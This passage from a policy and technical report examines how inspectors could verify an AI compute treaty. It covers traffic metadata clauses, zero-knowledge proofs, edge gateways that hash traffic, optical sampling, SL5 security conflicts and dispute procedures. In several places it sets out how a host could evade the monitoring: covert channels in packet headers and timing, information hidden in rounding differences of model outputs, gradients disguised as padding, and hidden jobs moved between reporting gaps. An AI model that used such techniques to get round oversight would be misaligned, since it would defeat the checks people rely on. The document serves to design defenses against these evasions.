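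Constant-rate padding is practical at the edge because text takes so little bandwidth, only 0.77 gigabits per second at full load in Cankaya's example of 256 accelerators. If such a unit always sent at that rate, neither an observer nor the inspector could see how busy the service was. The host could also disguise gradients as dummy packets, sending a full set for the 70-billion-parameter model in about 24 minutes. That is fast enough for two sites to train together with a method like DiLoCo. To prevent this, the clause could require the host to generate its dummy packets from an agreed seed, so that it could later prove that a sampled packet was a dummy.

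Padding traffic between racks would use more bandwidth and destroy most of the evidence. If the gradient exchange has to finish within one second of a ten-second step, each rack would have to send 245 gigabytes every second, and 90 percent of it would be dummy traffic. Idle racks would have to send the same amount to look like the others. The inspector could no longer tell which racks were training, so a clause should forbid padding inside the site or require devices to count real and dummy bytes separately.

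### A yes-or-no answer

Telling the inspector only whether traffic is above a threshold closes nearly all of these leaks, as long as the threshold stays fixed. If the inspector can choose a new threshold every day, they can combine the answers to estimate the traffic. Suppose a rack sends between 0 and 4,096 terabytes a day. The inspector first asks whether the figure is above 2,048, then halves the remaining range each day, and after 12 days knows the traffic to within 1 terabyte. This works because a long training run sends almost the same amount every day. The treaty would have to set the threshold in advance and limit how often the inspector could ask about the same rack.

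The bit in the three-level example is weak because it depends on a single total. A single bit could be much more useful if it showed, for example, whether any undeclared group of connected accelerators ran long enough to reach the limit. Calculating that bit takes the full flow records, which the host wants to keep private. The inspector would need a way to confirm, without seeing those records, that the host had calculated the bit correctly.

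### Proofs over hidden records

A zero-knowledge proof can provide this confirmation. An and colleagues built a system that proves statements about NetFlow records while the operator keeps them secret.

1. Each router commits to its log by publishing a hash every five seconds.
2. The operator collects the logs and combines the entries for each flow, for example by adding up the packets that different routers lost.
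3. The operator arranges the combined entries in a Merkle tree. Each leaf is the hash of one entry, and each node above it is the hash of the two nodes below. The single hash at the top, the root, changes if any entry changes.
4. A special program, called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, performs this work and produces a proof that it did so correctly. It checks the proof from the previous round, confirms that the logs match the published hashes, and updates the tree.
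5. The inspector sends a query, such as the total for all traffic between two addresses. The operator runs it in the virtual machine and returns the answer with a second proof.
6. The inspector checks both proofs. If the operator has altered a log since publishing its hash, it can't produce a valid proof.

In a simulation with four routers, the inspector could check each 256-byte proof in 3 milliseconds, but the operator needed about 87 minutes on a 16-core computer to combine 3,000 records and another 16 minutes to answer a query. The public output that accompanied the aggregation proof grew with the number of records and reached 177 kilobytes. That is about 59 bytes per record, nearly the size of a whole flow record in the 100,000-NIC example, so a treaty version would have to specify exactly what this output may contain.

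The system takes 87 minutes to process 3,000 records, or about two seconds per record. The 100,000-NIC site produces ten million records a second. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of records, proving one second of the site's records would take about 200 days.

Most of the delay comes from computing hashes inside a virtual machine built to run any program. An and colleagues cite a specialized system that can prove 600,000 hashes a second on a laptop. That system could prove the roughly 35,000 hashes needed for their 3,000 records in a small fraction of a second. A tree for the site's ten million connections would be taller and need roughly 25 hashes per record, or 250 million a second. Proving these would take about 420 such laptops in parallel, a small expense for a site with 100,000 accelerators. Proving only the port counters, at one report per NIC every 15 seconds, would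 take about 120,000 hashes a second, which one laptop could manage.

The software is already used outside laboratories. According to StarkWare's *Introducing S-two 2.0.0 for Developers* (2026), the company's new prover is open source and secures every block of its Starknet blockchain. Polyhedra, a rival company, reports speeds of 2.16 million hashes a second on a desktop processor and 16 million on a 256-core server in *Expander, Still the World's Fastest ZK Prover*. At the higher speed, about 16 servers could keep up with the site's flow records.

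These estimates are optimistic because they count only hashes. Polyhedra's figures are for Poseidon, a hash function that suits such proofs, while network devices normally use hash functions that take much longer to prove. Sorting accelerators into jobs would also add more work than a simple sum would. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, warn that published speeds often come from different tasks and hardware, and that how much a proof hides depends on the system and how it is used. A blockchain may need only a short proof that a calculation is correct, so a treaty could not assume that the fastest prover also keeps the records secret.

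An inspector who sees only proofs has to know in advance what to ask. An analyst with the flow records might notice an accelerator communicating with one more partner than expected, but a proof will show this only if someone has written a query for it. Repeated queries can also narrow down a secret figure, as changing thresholds can.

An and colleagues also assume that the routers log their traffic truthfully, so the inspector would still need independent measurements. After measuring a link, the inspector could check the result against the Merkle tree by asking for the matching entry and the 24 or so hashes that connect it to the root. This takes less than a kilobyte of data and reveals no other entry.

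*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a network to enforce rules on encrypted traffic without decrypting it. A user's computer proves to a device on the network that its encrypted message obeys a rule, for example that it isn't looking up a blocked website. The proof applies to the encrypted message the device receives, so the user can't substitute a false log entry. Checking a proof takes 2 to 5 milliseconds, but creating one takes several seconds, and tens of seconds for some uses. A NIC that sends 12 million packets a second could not attach a proof to each one. The method might suit a few sampled messages at the edge of a site, where a host could prove that an encrypted answer contained text and not part of a gradient.

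## What can the disclosed fields not show, and what could fill the gap?

Proofs and spot checks can establish that a flow summary is accurate. But the summary describes only how data moved, and many of the rules states might want concern what the machines did with it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya gives examples of such rules. Developers might need approval for each model before using it, and might have to keep even approved models away from banned uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers the banned use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. A model sends much the same packets whether it is writing scam messages or thank-you notes.

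Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about using high-level measurements such as power draw to tell training from inference. They find the information useful but too coarse to fully achieve any of their verification goals.

### Work and messages that the records miss

Network records also leave out traffic that never crosses the measuring point, and the number of accelerators that can communicate without crossing it is growing. According to Cankaya, Google can connect more than 9,000 of its accelerators in one "pod" before any traffic has to leave it. An inspector who measured only the links between pods could miss an entire frontier training run. If each accelerator ran at the speed of an H100, 9,000 of them would reach the 2025 draft agreement's limit in about 31 hours.

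An inspector who measured traffic closer to the accelerators would still need other sensors to identify work inside a single server. One option is a power probe. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports using one to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work on one accelerator with 97 percent accuracy.

The records can mislead through hidden messages as well as false job labels. The sender chooses the values of some header fields, and ordinary values look random. A host could use these fields, or the timing of its packets, to send instructions to a hidden job or get the job's results out, and an inspector who read every header might notice nothing unusual.

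Making more fields readable would not solve these problems. The inspector needs some hold on the content, even without being able to read it.

### A gateway at the edge of the site

With hash commitments, an inspector who has the hashes of everything that crossed a link can pick one months later and ask the host for the data behind it. The host can't substitute more innocuous data, because nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

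*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, describes a gateway that would fingerprint all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The gateway would usually sit just inside the point where the site removes internet encryption.

1. Before any packets arrive, a device from each side picks a list of random numbers and sends the other a commitment to it. Both devices then reveal their lists, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. Neither side controls the result.
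2. When a packet arrives, the gateway overwrites the header fields that the sender could have chosen freely, such as certain port numbers, with the next numbers from the combined list. It sets padding to zero and keeps a table of open connections so that replies still reach the right program.
3. It re-times the packet by releasing it on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor that the inspector trusts hashes the payloads, with an agreed number of packets in each hash.
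5. The hashes leave for the inspector over a separate fiber. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything on that fiber, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that the inspector receives nothing else.
6. A device that the host controls re-sends the hashes at set times, in case the inspector's processor tries to signal through timing or changes in the light. Another splitter lets the inspector's processor check that the host's device passed them on unaltered.

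Fixed values would be simpler than random ones in the second step, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can observe what those chips send. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are fairly easy to inspect.

A metadata clause could apply to the same link, since the gateway need not change addresses or packet lengths. The clause would have to specify which side of the gateway the host makes its flow records on, because port numbers and times would differ between the two sides.

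The hashes could reveal content if each covered too little text. Chatbots often send one token per packet in a standard wrapper, and a typical vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If the rest of the packet were predictable, an inspector could hash every possible packet in advance and look up each token of an answer. The researchers calculate that one specialized chip could also guess any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

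The host has to keep the original data for as long as the inspector may ask for it. For a site with 100,000 accelerators, the researchers estimate up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. The disks would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the site's cost.

Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle. Cankaya notes that most privacy-focused AI providers protect customers by keeping no logs and erasing conversations immediately. A host that had to answer challenges about last year's traffic could no longer promise this.

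### What random challenges can find

The inspector needs to check only a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 challenges, the inspector has a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1 percent of the records. This chance hardly depends on the total number of records, so a very large site needs no more challenges than a small one.

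However, 0.1 percent of a large site's traffic is still a lot. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 accelerators answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent is about 17 million requests. If a host misused an approved model for 10,000 requests in one day, 3,200 challenges would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of hitting one of them.

Sampling also can't detect a job that ran inside the site and sent nothing out, because the job would leave no hash at the edge. Compute accounting could help. If the verified answers account for nearly all the work the machines could have done, the machines had little capacity left for other jobs. A site that runs at half its capacity has ample spare capacity for them, so the inspector would need internal flow records or power readings to rule out hidden work.

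### The gateway's remaining weaknesses

The largest leak is in the model's answers. The inspector checks an answer by repeating the computation, but rounding differences between machines can change some tokens. If the inspector tolerates these differences, a host can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full load and the host controls every answer. The paper estimates the leak from faked hardware failures at about one kilobit a day.

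The best remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. The host would have to record the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how it split the work among accelerators, and how many requests it processed together at each moment. Cankaya has reproduced a small language model's computations bit for bit in software. The gateway paper also cites software DeepSeek released in April 2026 that makes a much larger model's computations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

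An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating AI chips in software takes about 10,000 times as much computation as the original run. Sampling could still make this practical, because re-running 3,200 requests this way would take as much computation as 32 million ordinary requests, or about 0.2 percent of a day's requests at the site with 200,000 accelerators.

As of June 2026, nobody had tested the gateway in hardware. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at a data center's edge typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange records its trading traffic with 60 specialized devices. But each of those systems has one trusted owner, so they don't show that the gateway would work between two states that distrust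 each other.

The gateway is also useless if much traffic can bypass it, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that parts for defenses against this would cost under 1 percent of the monitored cluster's price.

### Opening encrypted content only when challenged

Network taps help only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the keys, as Baker and colleagues point out. This matters less at the edge, where many sites already handle unencrypted traffic. Under a metadata clause, the host would probably encrypt its internal traffic as well, and a tap could then hash only ciphertext. The host could make that content checkable in several ways:

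| | Host keeps the session keys | Encryption ends before the monitored link | Inline device handles the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tap hashes | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| What the host supplies when challenged | The data and the old keys | The data | The data |
| Main drawback | The host must have access to the keys | Content crosses part of the site unprotected | Anyone who compromises the device can read the whole link |
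| Compatible with trusted execution? | Only if the chips can release their keys | Only if the host switches encryption off on that link | Perhaps, if the chips accept the device |

Keeping the session keys fits a metadata clause best, because traffic stays encrypted along its whole route and the host decrypts only the sessions that the inspector challenges. Those sessions are over by then, and their keys should protect nothing else.

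An AES-GCM ciphertext can be crafted to decrypt under more than one key, so the host should hand over a hash of each key when it starts using that key. A host that chose its own keys could also hide messages in them. The gateway paper suggests generating keys jointly, like the random numbers for the headers. But the inspector's device sees the result of that procedure, so keys would need a version that keeps the result secret from the inspector.

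Trusted execution environments obstruct this approach because they hide the keys from the host and may erase them after each session. Baker and colleagues suggest having the chips release keys to a few closely supervised machines, if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, the host could turn trusted execution off in normal operation and use it only for occasional tests on a small part of the site.

Cankaya mentions a possible workaround, an inline device that would decrypt the link's traffic, hash it and encrypt it again. The device would be more complex than a tap and would probably slow the link. The protected chips would also have to accept it as a legitimate partner, although they are designed to keep such intermediaries out. A host may therefore have to choose between hiding customers' data from its own staff and being able to prove its innocence later.

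### Inside a verification cluster

The inspector shouldn't see the traffic, however the host opens it. The data would go into a sealed verification cluster that releases only a verdict. Cankaya would place this cluster inside the host's data center, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The cluster would contain at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.

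The inspector sends the challenged hashes into the cluster over a one-way link. The host supplies the matching data and a list of which request or file each hash belongs to. Each set of computers then checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and determines whether the work was allowed. The cluster releases a verdict only if all the sets reach the same one. These checks would catch a false job label, which a metadata clause alone might never expose.

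The inspector's set could even use AI chips that the inspector doesn't trust. A small, simple computer would give such a chip the inputs but withhold the host's claimed result, so that a rigged chip couldn't copy it. The computer would then compare the chip's output with the claimed result.

Not every failure would be evidence of cheating. If the host can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data match but repeating the computation gives a different result, the host may have lied about the work or something may have malfunctioned, so the two sides would investigate. They would also investigate if the sets of computers produced different results.

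Putting a cluster at every site creates many places where secrets could leak to the inspector. One shared cluster would be easier to guard, but hosts would have to send their data to it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the cluster, so that no computer trusted by the inspector would handle the host's data. One such system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens as claimed. Cankaya estimates that at that speed, 100 accelerators could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests had broken the rules.

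Such proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, so small differences would remain. Most systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, including its number of layers, and a host that had agreed to disclose only metadata would probably object to that.

### Sampling the links between accelerators

The gateway covers only traffic at the edge, and the traffic between accelerators is far too heavy to record in full. Cankaya proposes random optical sampling. A splitter on every fiber that leaves a unit of 256 accelerators would divert 5 or 10 percent of the light to an optical switch. The switch would connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recording device.

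The device would examine about 0.01 percent of the traffic, and the host couldn't predict which part. If the switch picked one of 256 fibers at random every minute, a hidden job that kept ten of them busy would have about a 91 percent chance of being sampled within an hour.

A piece of a gradient or KV cache can contain so many numbers that it practically identifies the computation that produced it. The verification cluster could check a sample by repeating that computation. The host can't store all its internal traffic for later challenges, and if it recalculated the data with even one wrong bit, the hash would be different. The recording device may therefore have to keep the sampled data, not just a hash of it, at the host's site. If the traffic was encrypted, the host would still need the keys.

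Cankaya estimates the cost of parts as a share of the whole data center's cost:

| Where the taps go | What they capture | Cost of parts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers, administrators' commands | Under 0.01% | Hidden messages in the traffic |
| Links to storage | Models, training data, saved checkpoints | About 0.3 to 0.5% | Short bursts at very high speed |
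| Fiber links between accelerators | Gradients, activations, KV caches | About 0.2 to 1.5% | Weak light signals and unsuitable fiber |
| Copper cables inside racks | Exchanges within a rack | No estimate | Manufacturers would have to help |

The edge estimate assumes 100 times as much traffic as a site with 200,000 accelerators would need to serve a chatbot. The parts still cost only $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the site itself. Taps between accelerators at the same site would cost roughly $19 million to $140 million.

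The storage estimate is less certain because Cankaya's appendix gives a total of 0.6 to 0.75 percent, but the prices listed there add up to 0.3 to 0.5 percent. None of these figures includes the cost of the physical security needed to stop a host from routing traffic around the taps.

Splitters also weaken the signal on the working link. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers that suggest some links have so little light to spare that even a small loss would cause more failures. Splitters are impractical on much of the cheaper fiber used for short distances, and on Google's system, which sends light both ways through one fiber.

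The supply of optical switches could also be a problem. Equipping the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the worldwide stock expected by 2027, would take about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make just over 50,000 in 2029. An agreement that covered only a few large sites would need far fewer.

### When is metadata enough?

Metadata can be enough when a rule concerns the scale of the work and the site's wiring makes large jobs visible. For example, a site limited to serving finished models could use the layout Scher and Thiergart propose, with slow links between groups of 128 accelerators. Sustained heavy traffic between groups would break the rule whatever it contained, so the inspector wouldn't need to read it. Training methods that communicate very little could still go undetected.

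A single group could also train a model on its own, but at H100 speed it would need about three months to reach the 2025 draft agreement's limit. A monthly memory wipe could interrupt such a run, provided the host couldn't save the partly trained model elsewhere. Cankaya describes a way to check a wipe, in which the inspector fills the machines' memory and disks with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it back. A machine that had kept other data would not have room for all the random data.

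For rules about which models a host runs or what it uses them for, metadata is more useful as a trigger for challenges. Suppose one in 100,000 records at a site is false. With 3,200 random challenges, the inspector has only about a 3 percent chance of finding a false one. But if the flow records show a few machines behaving oddly for several hours, the inspector can challenge those machines' records instead. If these make up a thousandth of the total and include all the false ones, one in 100 of them is false, and 300 challenges would have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

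This works only if the host has already committed to the content. If nobody hashed the payloads from those hours, or the host didn't keep the keys, the inspector has nothing to open. A clause that relies on challenges should therefore require hashes and key storage from the first day. For traffic between accelerators, the inspector could use a suspicious flow record to point the optical switch at the right fiber. That might catch a job that runs for days, but it would be too late for one that had already finished.

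If a gateway hashes all traffic at the data center's edge and the inspector can have any answer recomputed, the sizes and times of individual packets add very little evidence. These fields also reveal the most about customers, so a treaty could end their collection at sites that meet both conditions.

Optical sampling would miss nearly all the traffic inside the site, and a hidden job might send nothing through the gateway for weeks, so inspectors would still need port counters and flow records to see how much data the machines exchanged and whether the declared jobs explain it. These records could also be available long before the optical taps, because NICs and switches already count traffic, while Cankaya expects it would take several years to produce enough equipment to sample links between accelerators worldwide.

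## Could hosts and inspectors both accept such a clause?

NICs and switches could supply traffic records fairly soon, but a host's own security staff might object to releasing them. The strictest rules now being prepared for AI data centers are in a draft standard called Security Level 5 (SL5), which aims to protect AI models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force behind the standard is a project inside a nonprofit, and AI companies' current best practices fall short of SL5. SL5 is not law, but a state that wanted to protect its leading AI sites would probably adopt something like it.

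### What the security standards forbid

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) includes a control, SC-8(1), that requires accelerators handling protected models to encrypt "all data" they send one another over chip-to-chip links. All traffic between facilities must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The control does not mention packet headers.

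The SL5 draft takes its control numbers from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalog has two separate controls for the information a metadata clause would disclose. SC-8(3) protects "message externals", which include headers and routing information, and SC-8(4) conceals communication patterns, such as the frequency and amount of traffic. SC-8(3) would be redundant if SC-8(1) already covered headers, so the SL5 draft appears to forbid readable content but not readable headers.

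A later version may be stricter. The draft leaves out SC-8(3) and SC-8(4), but it says SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security baselines. It lists the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 as one of the baselines it will map. The unofficial reference site myctrl.tools places both controls at that level, in its pages *SC-8(3) Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity* and *SC-8(4) Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity*.

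Even then, a host would have some flexibility, because both controls allow physical protection, such as guarded cables, in place of encryption. NIST explains that the controls apply to links that unauthorized people may be able to see. A host could therefore guard its cables and authorize the inspector to read certain fields, though its security officers might not agree to this.

Port counters and flow records don't require readable headers, but they have to reach the inspector, and SL5 prohibits connections to outside networks. It also caps the outgoing bandwidth of "weight enclaves", the isolated areas that hold the protected models, so that a thief could not copy a model out in a reasonable time. A connection fast enough for all the flow records from the 100,000-NIC site could carry out a 70-billion-parameter model in under four minutes. A connection just fast enough for the signed port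 counters would take about two days, and one just fast enough for hourly totals between racks would take about two years. A host that followed SL5 would have a good reason to keep detailed records on site and release only coarse ones.

The bandwidth cap also hides some transfers from the inspector, because larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives and would not appear in network records. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers might train across several sites by carrying gradients on such drives once a day. A clause would have to require a log of every drive that leaves an enclave, with its serial number, capacity and destination.

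NIST is also working on guidance for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), recommends end-to-end encryption but has no rule on packet headers. It also recommends monitoring communication patterns inside the site to detect attacks, so a host that followed this advice would already collect much of what an inspector wants. Its "verification-by-design" approach would build compliance checks into a data center from the start. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidance is voluntary for private companies but may later enter government contracts. SL5 could influence the final text, since NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk on SL5 in the same session as talks by Guo and Tomlinson.

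Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people discussed how to check compliance with AI agreements. They found "potential cruxes" between network taps and SL5's rules on encrypted traffic. They also discussed workarounds, but the report does not describe them. SL5 is a bigger obstacle for taps that hash content than for taps that read metadata.

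### The host's case

The host would probably object first that the records could be used for espionage. Traffic records can reveal a model's size and a company's plans, and the risk is even greater for a military user. US Department of Defense policy is to protect its communications from traffic analysis as well as interception. If military planners used a site, a sudden rise in its traffic could warn a rival that an operation was near, even if the records contained only hourly totals.

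The host might also fear an attack on the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Satellites can already find the buildings, but flow records would show which racks a large training run depends on and when it is close to finishing. A saboteur could use those records to choose a target and a time that would cause more damage with less effort.

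The clause would also set a precedent. Once the inspector has a server on site and a list of readable fields, it can ask for a longer list at every review. Each addition may seem small, and a host that refuses one will look as if it is hiding something.

An inspector could address most of these concerns by asking for less data. Totals for whole racks, kept on site under changing pseudonyms, would be of limited use to a saboteur. The treaty could require the host's consent for every new field, so that a technical body could update definitions but not widen access. The host would also receive the same records about its rival, which its own intelligence services might otherwise spend years trying to get. Military work still needs separate treatment, because the timing of a surge is itself secret and even coarse records reveal it.

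### The inspector's case

To get the records, the inspecting government has to open its own data centers to inspection and perhaps make concessions elsewhere. A cheating host can still manipulate the records, either by disguising its traffic or by falsifying every counter consistently. The inspecting government might then reassure its public and slow its own AI program based on records that its rival had manipulated.

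A host could reply that cheating would be difficult, because it would have to keep false figures consistent for months across NICs, switches, power meters and declared jobs. This is a good argument only if the inspector has some measurements of its own. Without them, the inspector would do better to reject the clause.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. For metadata, the most promising bargain seems to be that the host keeps detailed records at home and the inspector gets independent ways to check them.

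### Terms the negotiators would have to settle

Requiring both states to open the same number of sites would expose the state with fewer sites more. If one state has 40 large data centers and the other has 10, opening five each exposes an eighth of the first state's sites and half of the second's. Applying the same rules to every site above a certain number of accelerators would be fairer and harder to exploit. The states would also have to agree on when one may stop reporting because the other has stopped. A waiting period of, say, 14 days would keep a broken server from ending the exchange.

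**Storage.** The host loses control of the records if the inspector takes them home, but it can destroy them during a crisis if they stay on site. As a compromise, the inspector could receive port counters every hour while flow records stay in a sealed server that neither side can open alone. The inspector would also receive a daily hash of the stored records. SL5 requires the highest level of personnel clearance for anyone who enters its secure areas without an escort, so the server should be outside those areas. Otherwise, inspectors would need an escort for every visit.

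The clause would have to ban publishing the records or sharing them with companies, and keep the inspecting government from using them to plan sabotage or decide which chip exports to block. It could allow the records to be used only for checking compliance, name the officials who may see them, and require every search to be logged in a register that both sides can read.

Exempting individual military jobs would be easiest for the host and worst for the inspector, because the host could label any job military. A separate exempt hall with a fixed number of chips, its own power meter and no data cables to the rest of the site would be easier to check. But at the speed assumed in the 2025 draft agreement, 32 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a year. No useful military hall would be that small, so an agreement this strict could not leave military work unmonitored. If the aim were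 only to detect thousands of chips working for months, as Baker and colleagues propose, an exempt hall with a few hundred chips would do little harm. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even very sensitive uses, which would rule out any complete exemption.

Most of the work at a commercial cloud site is done for customers, so exempting customer work would leave little to monitor. The clause can require traffic counts without names or outside addresses, as the illustrative schedule does. Cloud companies would have to change their contracts, and some customers would probably move to sites too small for the agreement to cover.

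**New hardware.** The treaty itself can require records of which machines exchanged data, how much and when, while a revisable annex lists the specific fields. When a host installs new equipment, it could produce both the old and new reports on the same traffic for 30 days. If a host replaces 72-chip racks with 500-chip racks, much of the traffic that used to pass between racks stays inside a rack and disappears from the records, even though the host has broken no rule. The treaty could limit how many chips may exchange data unobserved and require an additional measuring point inside any rack that exceeds the limit.

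### From an anomaly to a challenge

The steps below show how a dispute could develop. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. The inspector's software finds a mismatch, and the inspector sends a query that names the machines, the times and the figures in question.
2. From that moment, the host must preserve all records, keys and saved models connected with those machines.
3. The host has 24 hours to explain the mismatch and supply supporting records.
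4. If the explanation is inadequate, the inspector can issue a challenge. The host must then open the relevant content inside a sealed verification cluster or admit inspectors within 48 hours.
5. If the host refuses, the machines have to stop work until it complies, and the inspector can report a violation.

The second step may be the most important, because a host could otherwise delete the evidence before replying. A panel with a neutral chair could decide within a few days whether an explanation is adequate, since the host will always think it is and a hostile inspector will always disagree. To prevent harassment, the treaty could allow unlimited queries but limit the number of challenges each year, without counting those that uncover a violation.

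These deadlines suit an anomaly in a few racks, but they are too slow for one that affects a whole large site, because such a site could reach the 2025 draft's limit within hours. If all reports from the site stopped, the host might have to pause its machines within an hour.

### A rack goes silent for six hours

Suppose a rack of 100 accelerators sends no reports from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. At one reading every 15 seconds, each of its NICs misses 1,440 counter reports. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so even an honest host will have gaps like this.

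The missing time is not enough for a banned training run. At H100 speed, the rack could have performed about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 0.2 percent of the 2025 draft's limit and about a fifth of the level at which supervision starts. Whether the host has broken the treaty depends on how the clause is written:

| Wording | What the six-hour gap means |
|---|---|
| "The host shall report the counters of every NIC every 15 seconds." | A violation, even if the rack had lost power |
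| "The host shall make reasonable efforts to report the counters." | A fault, unless the inspector can prove that the host was careless or acted on purpose |
| "The host shall report any gap within one hour of its start and account for the missing period within 24 hours." | A fault if the host accounts for the period, and otherwise grounds for a challenge |

The first wording would produce so many violations that both sides would soon ignore them. The second would let a cheating party blame every gap on a broken server. The third is the most useful because it makes the outcome depend on evidence, most of which would come from equipment outside the rack.

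If the rack lost power, the power meter should show a drop and the neighboring switches should show dead links. If only the reporting software crashed, the rack would have kept working and the switches would have kept counting its traffic. A rack in the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier would have sent about 530 terabytes to the next rack during those six hours. The NICs also keep running totals, so subtracting the last reading before the gap from the first one after it gives the missing traffic, unless a restart has reset the counters. In both cases the host could show that it had a fault.

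In a third case, the rack drew full power, the switch records for the same six hours are also missing, and a restart has erased the NICs' totals. This could still be a chain of accidents, but the host can't account for the period, so the inspector could issue a challenge. The host would be in violation if it had not reported the gap on time or if it refused the challenge. The inspector would not have to prove what the rack had been doing.

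The total length of the gaps matters much more than any single gap. If each of the site's 1,000 racks had one six-hour gap a year, the gaps would total 6,000 rack-hours, enough for 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than twice the limit. A host could try to use that time by saving a hidden job and moving it from rack to rack as gaps occurred. The clause should therefore also cap total unexplained time across the site. At H100 speed, a rack would need about 28 hours to reach the level at which supervision starts, so a cap of 24 unexplained rack-hours a year would keep hidden work below that level. Faster chips would require a lower cap.

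### Where governments stand

No government seems to have offered to open its AI data centers to foreign inspectors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. A week earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi. No agreement on inspections appears to have followed.

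US and Chinese officials have at least described the problem that inspections are supposed to solve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes US Vice President JD Vance's answer when an interviewer asked whether his government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 of the dangers of "disorderly competition" between countries. Neither man endorsed inspections. Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a working verification system would change leaders' decisions.

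The technology is not ready either. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That is a reason to begin testing before there is a treaty.

### What a pilot could test

One company could run the first pilot without any government's involvement. It would set aside a few racks, train an open model on them, and produce the counters and flow records that a clause would require. One team would try to hide a second training run from the inspectors, and another would try to extract secrets from the records. Running both tests on the same records would show how much each added field helps detection and how much secret information it reveals.

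Equipment should not be a major obstacle. Cankaya reports that small demonstrations can use off-the-shelf parts and still come fairly close to what a treaty would need. Programmable network cards (NICs) are easier to experiment with, while reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) offer better security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration version of the more complex gateway, which would hash all traffic at a site's edge, would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

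The pilot should include deliberate failures, such as disconnected cables, crashed reporting software and racks that go silent for six hours. The organizers could then measure how many gaps the host explains within 24 hours and how many faults unrelated to cheating would have led to a challenge. If a small cluster produced several such challenges a month, the rules would be unworkable at a site with 100,000 accelerators.

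The same cluster could help resolve the conflict with SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have asked AI companies and security researchers for comments based on practical experience. A company could configure its network to encrypt everything except addresses and lengths, then ask the task force whether the result meets SC-8(1). The next version of the standard could then specify who may read headers and under what physical protection.

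In a second stage, the United States and China could each offer one civilian research cluster that runs only open models. Neither would risk much, because the models would already be public. Each side's engineers could inspect the other's equipment and practice sending queries. This stage would be a poor test of how a state behaves when it has something to hide, so the host should cooperate fully with the team that tries to cheat and give it control of the host's counters.
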